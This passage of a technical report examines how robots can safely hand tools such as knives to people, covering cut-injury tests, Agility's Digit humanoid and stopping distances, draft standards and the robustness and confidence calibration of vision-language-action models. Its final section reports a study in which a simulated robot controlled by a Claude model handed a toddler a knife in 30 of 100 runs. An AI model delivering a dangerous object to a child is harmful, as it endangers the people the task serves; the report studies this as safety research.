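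Some experimental evidence supports limiting a robot's speed. Kirschner and colleagues dropped edged weights on pig claws and chicken drumsticks 468 times, with the specimen unable to recoil. They concluded that a robot can probably avoid causing open wounds if it stays below 0.5 m/s. They then had a robot drive a Phillips screwdriver at 0.1 m/s into pig claws tied to a wooden wall. The tip struck bone 16 times, leaving eight imprints and no cuts. This is encouraging for screwdrivers, but with only 16 hits, the true rate of cuts could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence).

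The results are much less informative about knives, because the weights had right-angled edges or the edge of a 1.5 mm sheet, not a ground blade, and the researchers left sliding contact to later work. The force at which skin cuts occurred also varied by animal, averaging 496 newtons in pig claws and 78 newtons in chicken with the pointed shape. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it, so the pig results may make the contact look safer than it would be for a person.

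A speed limit on the robot also controls only the robot's part in the collision, since v in the formula is the relative speed. If the mechanic reaches up at 1 m/s and meets a stationary blade, the limit has no effect. It doesn't help either if the mechanic is holding the blade and pulls, because the mechanic's own motion then causes the sliding.

Handle-first grasping helps only if the robot identifies the handle correctly, so developers would have to measure how often it offers the blade instead.

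Covering the edge is the most promising precaution because the existing limits apply to a sheathed knife. It is blunt, so an engineer can measure its force and pressure on a hand in the usual way. The cover should be attached to the knife rather than the gripper, because pulling the knife out of a guard on the gripper would bare the edge while the person's hand is still close to the robot arm.

For the mechanic, this could be as simple as the robot handing over a utility knife with its blade retracted, then withdrawing before the mechanic slides the blade out. The developers would still have to show that the robot never picks up an open knife and that the blade stays in if the knife slips or falls. A holder that only fits closed knives could do much of this without a camera or trained network. Handing over a closed knife is probably better than trying to find a safe speed for an open blade.

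Some tools have no cover, and some jobs need the blade exposed from the start. In these cases, developers would need injury data from tests that press and slide real blades against material that resembles living human skin. They would also have to show how often the edge comes near a hand, and that the arm stops in time when it does, even if a sensor has failed.

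## Agility's Digit: from a fenced cell to a monitored distance

How a robot can stop safely depends on what holds it up. Pressing the emergency stop on an arm bolted to a bench cuts the power and brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays roughly where it is. A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance, so cutting its power makes it collapse, perhaps onto a person, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out.

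Digit is a two-legged robot that moves containers and parts in warehouses and factories. Its maker, the American company Agility Robotics, has had to deal with this problem in every version. *Built for the Real World* is the company's own account of how the safety design changed.

### Stopping a machine that balances

A fall develops quickly. Suppose a standing robot behaves like a weight on a rigid rod of height h and leans by a small angle θ₀. If nothing corrects the lean, it grows as

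θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If h is 1 m, a lean of 1 degree becomes about 11 degrees after one second, and half a second later the robot is well on its way to the floor. A real humanoid without power would probably go down sooner, because its knees would fold.

Engineers therefore distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest and then cuts the power. A balancing robot needs a category 1 stop, but it must also end in a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting, or have someone support it. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the robot stops while standing, and operators can then attach it to a harness before they switch it off.

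### Digit behind barriers

Agility says the third generation of Digit had only one functional safety feature, a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller that let other equipment communicate with the robot. This created a new danger, because Digit fell over if it lost its connection to the controller.

Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot. This is a small industrial computer, separate from the main control system, that can intervene if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which works even if the robot loses communication, and a handheld control unit for the customer's staff.

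According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the controller's safety functions reach performance level d, the second highest of five levels. At this level, the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. This figure covers how reliably the controller performs its function, such as starting a stop when someone presses the button, but not the chance that Digit falls during the stop.

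Agility did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby, and every humanoid it has deployed operates in a work cell. Falls are one reason. An Agility co-founder told IMechE, Britain's professional body for mechanical engineers, that when Digit trips with all its systems working, it thrusts its arms towards the ground and catches itself, as a person would. This may protect the robot, but if the gripper held an open knife, the same reflex would drive the blade towards the floor, where the mechanic under the car is lying.

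### What Agility claims for Digit 5

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as its first version for work without barriers. The technology site techAU lists it at 129 kg and 1.81 m tall, with a payload of 22.7 kg, about 40% more than Digit 4's. If the robot fell and its centre of mass dropped 0.8 m, the fall would release about 1,000 joules. That is roughly two thousand times the energy that the ISO/TS 15066 contact limit allows for a brief impact on the back of a free hand.

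Digit 5 detects nearby people using sensors and software that runs on an onboard NVIDIA computer. It can then move around the person, stop or sit down, and it gives visual and audible signals of what it is about to do. A separate safety controller triggers the protective responses if someone comes too close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

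Sitting is a sensible response, because a seated robot doesn't have as far to fall. But the safety controller still depends on software to detect people, and a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a car looks quite different from someone walking through a warehouse. If the software misses the mechanic, the controller won't respond, however reliable its electronics are.

The launch reports cite no certificate or independent test to support Agility's claims, and techAU notes that Digit 5 still has to be certified. Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union rules and does not always involve an outside test. Before the launch, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, acknowledged in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid had a certificate for work outside a protected area.

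The company plans early access for the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* had reported that early units would reach customers in December 2026, so the schedule may have slipped.

Robots with fixed bases are further ahead. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, had certified its MR-1 industrial arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm detects approaching objects, adjusts its speed and works without a fence. Although this is the manufacturer's own account, it suggests that the distance-keeping part of the problem can be solved, at least for a robot that cannot fall over.

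### How far away a safe distance is

Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that a robot shares a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, contrasted this with "collaborative safety", in which a person and a robot can touch the same piece at the same time. A handover requires collaborative safety, so even if Digit 5 does everything Agility claims, that won't show it can put a tool into someone's hand.

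The necessary distance can be calculated. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the protective separation distance, the gap at which a robot must begin to stop so that it comes to rest before a person reaches it. In slightly simplified notation, this is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + D_s + C + Z

v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system needs to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and D_s is how far it travels while stopping. C allows for the part of a person's body, such as an outstretched arm, that gets past the sensors before they respond. Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the engineer assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

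The specification was written for industrial arms, but the same reasoning applies to a walking robot. The values in this example are invented. A humanoid walks towards someone at 1 m/s, its system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and it needs another second and 0.5 m to stop. C and Z together are 0.4 m. In the second column, the robot has to sit down, so stopping takes two seconds. In the third, the robot is standing still and its arm can stop instantly.

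| Part of the distance | Walking, then stopping | Walking, then sitting | Standing, instant stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.92 m | 3.52 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0 m |
| C and Z | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| Total | 3.02 m | 4.62 m | 0.72 m |

Most of the distance in the first two columns comes from the person, who keeps walking while the robot stops. Sitting down makes the robot more stable but takes longer, so the robot has to begin while the person is further away. If the robot stops but remains standing, the person may be right next to it when it loses its balance, a danger the formula does not include.

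Even the idealised robot in the last column needs a gap of 0.72 m, but in a handover the gap between tool and hand is zero. A bolted arm can hold out the tool and stop completely before the person walks up and takes it, although its gripper still has to open while the hand is there. A standing humanoid never stops completely, because its joints keep correcting its balance, and each correction can move the tool.

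Cooperative safety is better suited to an indirect handover, in which the robot puts the tool down and moves away. But with the values above, a robot that stops 3 m from a person would have to leave the knife well out of the mechanic's reach.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

The formula assumes that the robot stops successfully once it begins to stop. For a humanoid, this depends on what it is doing when the stop begins. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to predict the outcome. Their method, PRISM, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens. It trains a neural network to estimate, from the robot's current state x,

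V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches a stable stopping posture in time, without a fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation | the stop begins in x)

A state counts as safely stoppable if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A separate program, the fallback controller, stops the robot by moving it into an upright posture with its arms at its sides.

Training the network requires examples of failed stops, but producing them on a real robot could wreck it. The researchers instead loaded recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted whether it succeeded. Most states in a normal run are easy to stop from, so sampling them evenly yields few informative examples. PRISM first samples three runs evenly and trains the network on the results. It then tests the network on a fixed set of labelled states to find where the errors are largest. Next, it takes samples from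 three more runs, many where the robot enters such states and few elsewhere, adds them to the training data and trains the network again.

Sun and colleagues tested this with a Unitree G1, a humanoid slightly over 1.2 m tall, which took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. They collected 40 runs on the real robot and 400 in simulation. In the real runs, they projected virtual obstacles onto the scene through a headset so the robot could "collide" with them without damage. They compared PRISM with networks trained on evenly spaced samples.

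| Test and method | Training runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
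| Real robot, even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

With a similar number of labelled states, PRISM recognised more of the dangerous ones than sampling states evenly did. With the same number of runs, sampling evenly did about as well but needed about 70% more labels. PRISM therefore mainly saves simulation time. On the real robot, PRISM missed about 6% of the unsafe states and flagged 30% of the safe ones as unsafe.

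Those real-robot figures come from only five runs that the network had not seen in training. The labels for the real runs came from replaying the recorded states in simulation, so the figures show how well the network predicts simulated stops. The network did not trigger any stops itself, and Sun and colleagues left that step to later work.

In simulation, raising the floor's friction above normal also cut the share of unsafe states the network recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. When a foot cannot slip slightly, a hard stop can tip the robot over the foot's edge, and the network had not learned to recognise this failure. Friction might vary within a single garage, for example between smooth concrete and a rubber mat.

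Sun and colleagues suggest that the method can satisfy SIL 2, a reliability level in functional safety, because with a stricter threshold it recognized more than 99% of unsafe states. This seems too optimistic. The figure comes from simulation, and at that threshold the network also classed 38% of safe states as unsafe. For a protective function in frequent use, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and that rate cannot be inferred from the share of states classified correctly.

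The most important finding for tool handovers may be that unsafe stops typically occurred when the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something on its way to the stopping posture. The network's risk estimate was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, the phases closest to a handover. The fallback controller did not account for the surroundings. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute notes that moving to the neutral posture can be risky if people are nearby or the robot is holding an object.

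If the robot is holding an open knife, lowering the arm to its side sweeps the blade through the space where the receiver may be standing, or down towards a mechanic on the floor. Digit 5's seated posture could cause the same problem. Keeping the arm still and restoring balance with the legs alone would probably be better, but developers would have to test whether the robot can stay upright that way. A legged robot that stops whenever it is unsure of its task would need the same test.

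### Standards still in draft

The existing standards do not cover a robot like Digit. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced.

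ISO lists the standard as a committee draft open for consultation. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint also says publication is expected by mid-2028. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version. If Digit 5 and the standard both stay on schedule, the robot will be on general sale before the standard that covers it is published. Agility is helping to write the standard and a related American technical report.

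Even the finished document would leave many questions about knife handovers unanswered. It covers the robot itself, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A separate Part 2 is planned for particular applications, and ISO 10218 treats the held tool as part of the application. The draft also excludes loads whose nature can lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metals and acids, but does not specify whether these include blades.

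Agility is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the use of AI in safety functions such as detecting people. The company argues that developers should measure how often an AI model fails and why, and should keep monitoring it after deployment in case its performance declines or it encounters conditions nobody anticipated. This would be directly relevant to a robot that has to recognise a mechanic under a car, but Agility has not given any figures.

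According to Agility, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. The company plans to expand in Europe at about the same time, so Digit 5 will probably have to comply with the new rules.

### The commercial case and the evidence

Agility has strong reasons to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a customer cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. Barriers also prevent Digit from doing useful jobs such as fetching a box from a loading dock, which ITPro reports that customers want.

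Much of Agility's future depends on solving this. The company reports about $300 million in multiyear orders, but in 2025 it had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. Its safety claims may be true, but these figures are a good reason to want someone else to check them.

Recent accidents have been fairly minor. Mint describes a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. The child was not seriously hurt, and manufacturers said they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. However, many robots in industry work behind barriers, so this record is little evidence of what would happen without barriers. The same report mentions concern about falling robots that weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg), and Digit 5 is considerably heavier.

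Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was once close to a Digit when it fell and has avoided walking humanoids since. According to Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, he thinks current walking robots are virtually impossible to certify for areas they share with people. That may be too pessimistic if sitting down works as Agility intends, but some manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate, for example, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low. A wheeled base would suit a robot that hands over tools, which needs long arms more than legs.

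Koetsier (2026) observes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages* that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare situations that determine whether it is safe. Agility's chairman, Damion Shelton, accepts part of this criticism. In his US Senate testimony, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), he acknowledged that safety often lags behind technical ability and said that the industry owes the public a safety argument backed by data.

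Agility says its robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the true rate could be as high as about one in 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Performance level d allows at most one in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate through operation alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 150 robots working 20 hours a day for nearly three years.

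Engineers usually avoid such long trials by calculating a controller's reliability from its design and the known failure rates of its parts. This works for a relay or a circuit board, but a neural network can fail to detect a person even when every component is working, so its developers have to test it on many scenes, including unusual ones. For handovers, those scenes would have to include hands within reach of the gripper, but the barriers around Digit have so far kept hands away.

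## Vision-language-action models in changed scenes

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, then told a robot to put the bottle in a basket. The arm reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. A robot that made the same mistake might bring the mechanic an open knife because it lay where the screwdriver used to be.

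### Why the policy keeps moving

The habit begins in training, which in its simplest form minimises

Loss = −Σ log π(a | o, l)

where a is the demonstrator's movement in response to image o and instruction l, and the sum runs over all the recorded moments. Each of these moments comes with a movement, even if the movement is to stay still. A demonstrator who waits for a hand teaches the network to wait in similar scenes, but no recording teaches it to stop because a scene is strange. "I do not know" is not among its possible outputs. The loss also covers only recorded scenes, so training does not directly control what the network does in others.

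Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, describe a movement with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The network picks each number from a fixed list. It gives every candidate k a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a strange scene lowers the scores to −8, −9 and −10, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so one candidate always ranks highest, even if all of them are bad. A strange scene may even out the probabilities, which would be a useful warning, but training doesn't guarantee this.

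Other VLAs have no such list. One is π0.5, made by the company Physical Intelligence, which Xu and colleagues used for the chair task. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them a little at a time:

a ← a + δ · v(a, τ, o, l)

Here v is the direction the network computes, δ is the size of the shift, and τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished movement. After a fixed number of shifts, the numbers form an action chunk. A diffusion policy also turns noise into movement step by step. Neither method checks whether the image resembles the training data, so a completely black image would still produce a movement.

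If a developer runs a vision-language-action model 100 times on the same image, the spread in the sampled actions mostly reflects how much the demonstrators varied in similar scenes. If half of them reached round a mug on the left and half on the right, the samples would fall into two groups, both fine. If all of them took a knife from the same spot, all 100 samples might move the arm to that spot even after someone had moved the knife. Close agreement is weak evidence that the actions are right, because the samples come from one network and share its mistakes.

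### How small errors add up

A slightly wrong movement takes the arm to a position that the demonstrators never reached. The next image is less like those in the demonstrations, so the next movement may be worse. The false starts in the chair task developed this way.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classical upper bound on this effect. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in scenes like the demonstrator's. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error, so an error at step t spoils that step and all later ones. Adding up the steps gives

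expected spoiled steps ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of T. At ten steps per second, a ten-second handover has 100 steps. If ε is one in a thousand, up to 5 steps are spoiled on average, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. If the handover takes twice as long, the bound rises to 20 steps.

The bound describes the worst case, and modern policies often do better. In the chair task, π0.5 recovered from its only mistake. Action chunks also reduce the number of decisions. Developers can add recordings in which a person corrects the robot from positions it reached by itself, and under some conditions errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task. For a knife, however, the most useful corrections would start with the blade too close to a hand, and those are too dangerous to record with a real blade.

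### Changing the scene in simulation

Most robustness tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. According to Zhou and colleagues, its test scenes differ from its training scenes only in object positions, and too slightly for a person to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating what it learned.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these scenes and tested ten models. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for four of them.

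| Change | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 4.3 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 50.3 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 71.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 59.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 25.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 34.3 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

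Some of the changes were too large to call modest, as the researchers do. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away, and a camera bolted to a workshop wall would not move that much. The results for the starting pose are harder to dismiss, because a robot that fetches tools all day will often start from wherever the last job left its arm.

Several models performed well under different lighting, apparently because they also use a camera on the robot's wrist. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. A wrist camera may help less in a handover, since the tool in the gripper can block its view of the receiver's fingers.

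Extra objects on the table had little effect on five of the models, but moving the target object had a large effect. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the object usually stood rather than what it was.

OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction as with one. When it was asked for tomato sauce instead of soup, its success rate dropped nearly to zero because it usually still fetched the soup. The paper's claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong, since rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 percentage points on average, and a blank instruction lowered success on long tasks. Still, a mechanic who asks for a different tool in a familiar scene may get the usual one.

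Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. It succeeded less often than it would have if each change had reduced success independently. The garage would probably differ from the training scenes in several ways.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. All three normally succeeded in over 90% of attempts, but some changes reduced this to zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when the object was moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. On tasks with different goals, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts with moved objects, while the other two never did. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters left the robot's path almost unchanged.

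The researchers attribute all this to rote memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up from the same university, points out that such behaviour does not by itself prove memorisation. For safety, the cause matters less than the behaviour, because the arm completes its movement towards the wrong place either way.

### Whether newer models do better

The gap between success rates in changed and unchanged scenes has narrowed on LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the original models without extra training, averaged 69.6% in changed scenes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives 84.6% for π0.5. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, compared with 98.2% in unchanged scenes. Another recent model, ABot-M0, fell from 96.8% to 80.0% in *RoboSeed* (2026).

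Average scores can hide how poorly a model handles particular changes, though. The model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) averaged 72.7% but scored only 41.5% when the camera moved. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) handled camera changes well but lighting changes poorly, and its success rate fell from 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 53.3% at the hardest.

Tests with other changes show less progress. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), π0.5 dropped from 97.0% to 62.7% and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 from 95.0% to 57.4%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks, making some changes before the robot started and others while it was working. These are some of its success rates, in percent.

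| Model | No change | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

The newer models are better, but even the best lost at least 16 points. Simulation may also overstate their abilities. MolmoAct2, which did well on the unchanged simulated tasks, failed most of its trials on Robocurve's real arms, although those tasks were different.

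In one of the changes, the object's destination moves during the task, much as a receiver might move their hand. LingBot-VA, which had the highest average when scenes changed during the task, succeeded in 29.2% of these attempts, compared with 56.7% when the destination had already been changed before the task began.

Better vision alone would probably not solve this. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a policy succeeded less often after an object was moved, even when it was given the object's correct new location, because the part of the model that produces movements adapted poorly to the new position. A robot might therefore locate the mechanic's hand correctly and still steer the knife badly.

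The largest recent improvement came from a general-purpose model that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained through trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. The model writes out its reasoning before each movement. On LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, compared with 0.75% for π0.5 in earlier work. This suggests that failing to follow new requests is a weakness of imitation-trained VLAs, not of learned robot policies in general.

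But the new model succeeded in only 74.4% of ordinary LIBERO attempts, far below the best VLAs. It succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot. It also waits for the arm to stop before it observes the scene again and reasons about the next movement, and a person can easily move their hand in that time.

### What a VLA's confidence measures

A policy that often fails in changed scenes could still be useful if it reported low confidence before failing. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this for OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, which all choose from lists of candidates with a softmax. They took the probability of each selected candidate and averaged these values. For OpenVLA, with its seven numbers, this gives

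c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)/7

The number c measures how strongly the model prefers its next movement. The researchers mostly calculated it before the first movement, when stopping is safest. They had to check whether c predicts success on the whole task, because it was not trained to do so.

The study tested 22 combinations of model and LIBERO task group, including compressed versions of OpenVLA, with 500 attempts each. To measure calibration, it sorted each combination's attempts by confidence into 12 equal groups and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average difference, called the expected calibration error, ranged from 4.6 percentage points for MolmoAct on one task group to 38.1 for OpenVLA on long tasks, which it completed only 53% of the time. The error can reflect overconfidence or underconfidence. UniVLA had an error of 16 points on tasks where it succeeded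 97% of the time, so it must have been mostly underconfident.

However, a low calibration error does not make confidence useful for deciding when to stop. A model that reported its average success rate before every attempt would be well calibrated, but its confidence would not distinguish failures from successes. The Brier score tests both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Reporting a model's overall success rate s for every attempt would score s(1 − s). For OpenVLA on long tasks, this is 0.25, whereas the model's own confidence scored 0.40. The constant guess scores better in all 22 combinations that Zollo and Zemel report. Nobody knows s exactly in advance, but the comparison shows that confidence before the first movement was a poor guide to which attempts would fail.

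Two adjustments improved calibration. In the first, a language model rewrote the instruction in 20 ways, and the researchers averaged the resulting confidence values while the robot followed the original wording. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error by about 40% on two of three task groups, for example from 8.8 to 5.3 points, but hardly changed it for the other models. The second adjustment, action-wise Platt scaling, corrects the confidence for each of the seven numbers separately. It replaces a probability p with

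1/(1 + exp(−(αp + β)))

and finds the best α and β for each number from past attempts. This helps because a model may be too sure about rotation but not about the gripper. In some cases, it reduced the error by almost 20% compared with a single correction for all seven.

Confidence was most informative around the middle of a task, when the average difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts was largest. The difference shrank again towards the end. After knocking something over, a model may still assign high confidence to a particular next movement even though the task has already failed. For a handover, this suggests checking confidence after the robot has picked up the tool and before it approaches the person. The reading would probably be much less reliable during the release.

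Zollo and Zemel illustrate such a check with a robot placing a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the arm near an object if confidence falls into the lowest tenth of values for that stage of the task. The rule would have stopped one attempt before the robot knocked the bottle over, but it would also have interrupted one that succeeded.

These results come from simulated robots in mostly familiar scenes. They also do not apply directly to π0.5, which has no list of candidates whose probabilities could be averaged. So they do not show how well calibrated the policy from the chair task would be when a gloved hand appears from under a car.

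### Unfamiliar scenes that end well

An unfamiliar scene, low model confidence and a failure can each occur without the others. A hand in an orange glove may be new to the robot, yet the handover may go smoothly. A knife may also slip in a familiar scene because its handle is greasy, even while the model's confidence in its next movement remains high.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) measured how often unfamiliar scenes lead to failure. Zhu, Liu and Liu ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in scenes that each had one of the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded 751 times and failed 649 times. A robot that refused to act in any unfamiliar scene would have avoided all 649 failures but also given up the 751 successes. This may be a good trade when the robot is handing over an open knife, since a needless stop only wastes some time and a failure could cut off someone's finger. In an ordinary warehouse,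 people would probably switch the safeguard off. Refusing to act in unfamiliar scenes would also not prevent every failure, because OpenVLA failed in 17% of attempts on the same group of tasks in Zollo and Zemel's tests with unchanged scenes.

The robot would also have to detect that a scene is unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal representation of the first image and the instruction. It flagged 85% of the changed scenes and wrongly flagged 6% of the unchanged ones. It detected every camera change but only 61% of changes in object layout, the category that includes moved objects. It ran only at the start of each attempt, so it would also miss a hand that arrives later.

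Some researchers try to predict a vision-language-action model's failures, either from its internal features or from how its outputs change under small disturbances. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the second method.

### Too few reaching hands, and whether more data would help

LIBERO's tasks involve no people, and handovers are rare in VLA research. Xu and colleagues report that nearly all VLA research concerns robots that work alone. The few VLA projects on collaboration mostly use input designed for one particular interaction or require the person to tell the robot what to do. General training data therefore probably contains few examples of a person reaching for something in the robot's gripper.

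Even recordings of handovers only briefly show the important moment, when a hand is held out to receive something. If a two-minute recording contains six handovers and the hand is held out for two seconds in each, only a tenth of the images show that moment. The recordings for the chair task also contain no example of someone reaching up from the floor.

Supporters of VLAs can reply that this shortage is temporary, and that more data and larger models will make more scenes familiar. Some evidence supports them. π0.5 tolerated bigger displacements than π0, and according to Zhou and colleagues it is larger and learned from more varied data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated recordings with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, and from 67.9% to 79.5% on average across LIBERO-Plus.

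However, the improvement did not carry over to kinds of change missing from the additional recordings. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s tests, the retrained model succeeded in 59.2% of attempts when the scene had changed before the task began, compared with 59.3% for the version without those recordings. When the scene changed during the task, the figures were 63.8% and 64.3%. Even on LIBERO-Plus, the retrained model succeeded in only 30.3% of attempts from a different starting pose.

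So developers would have to anticipate and record variations in how people receive a tool, such as wearing gloves, adopting different postures, withdrawing a hand or reaching for the wrong end. This is slower than varying a simulated kitchen because each recording takes two people, as in the chair task. Blunt copies of knives would make the work safe, and simulated people could supply some of the variety if their hands moved realistically. But even a policy that recognised every hand might still give a knife to someone who should not have one.

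## Deciding whether a handover is safe: Claude in a simulated robot, and filters that override a model

In one set of simulations, a robot controlled by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic ran these simulations as part of a study of the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model answered questions about the scenarios in text and controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

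### Good answers, bad deliveries

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they behaved much less safely when they controlled the robot. According to the researchers, this was because the models often failed to understand their surroundings. If a written scenario mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to judge whether the toddler should have the knife. A model controlling a robot first has to work out from what it observes that the object is a knife and the person is a toddler.

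A model with perfect judgement can still make an unsafe handover if it doesn't reliably recognise what is in front of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises the knife in 90% of runs and the toddler in 90%, independently, and always refuses when it recognises both. It recognises both in 81% of runs, so it could still deliver the knife in the other 19%.

How much a model has to work out also depends on how it controls the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies, including an arm and a real four-legged robot, using controls that ranged from direct motor commands to more general instructions. With general instructions, the model has less geometry to work out, but it still has to recognise what it is carrying and who it is carrying it to.

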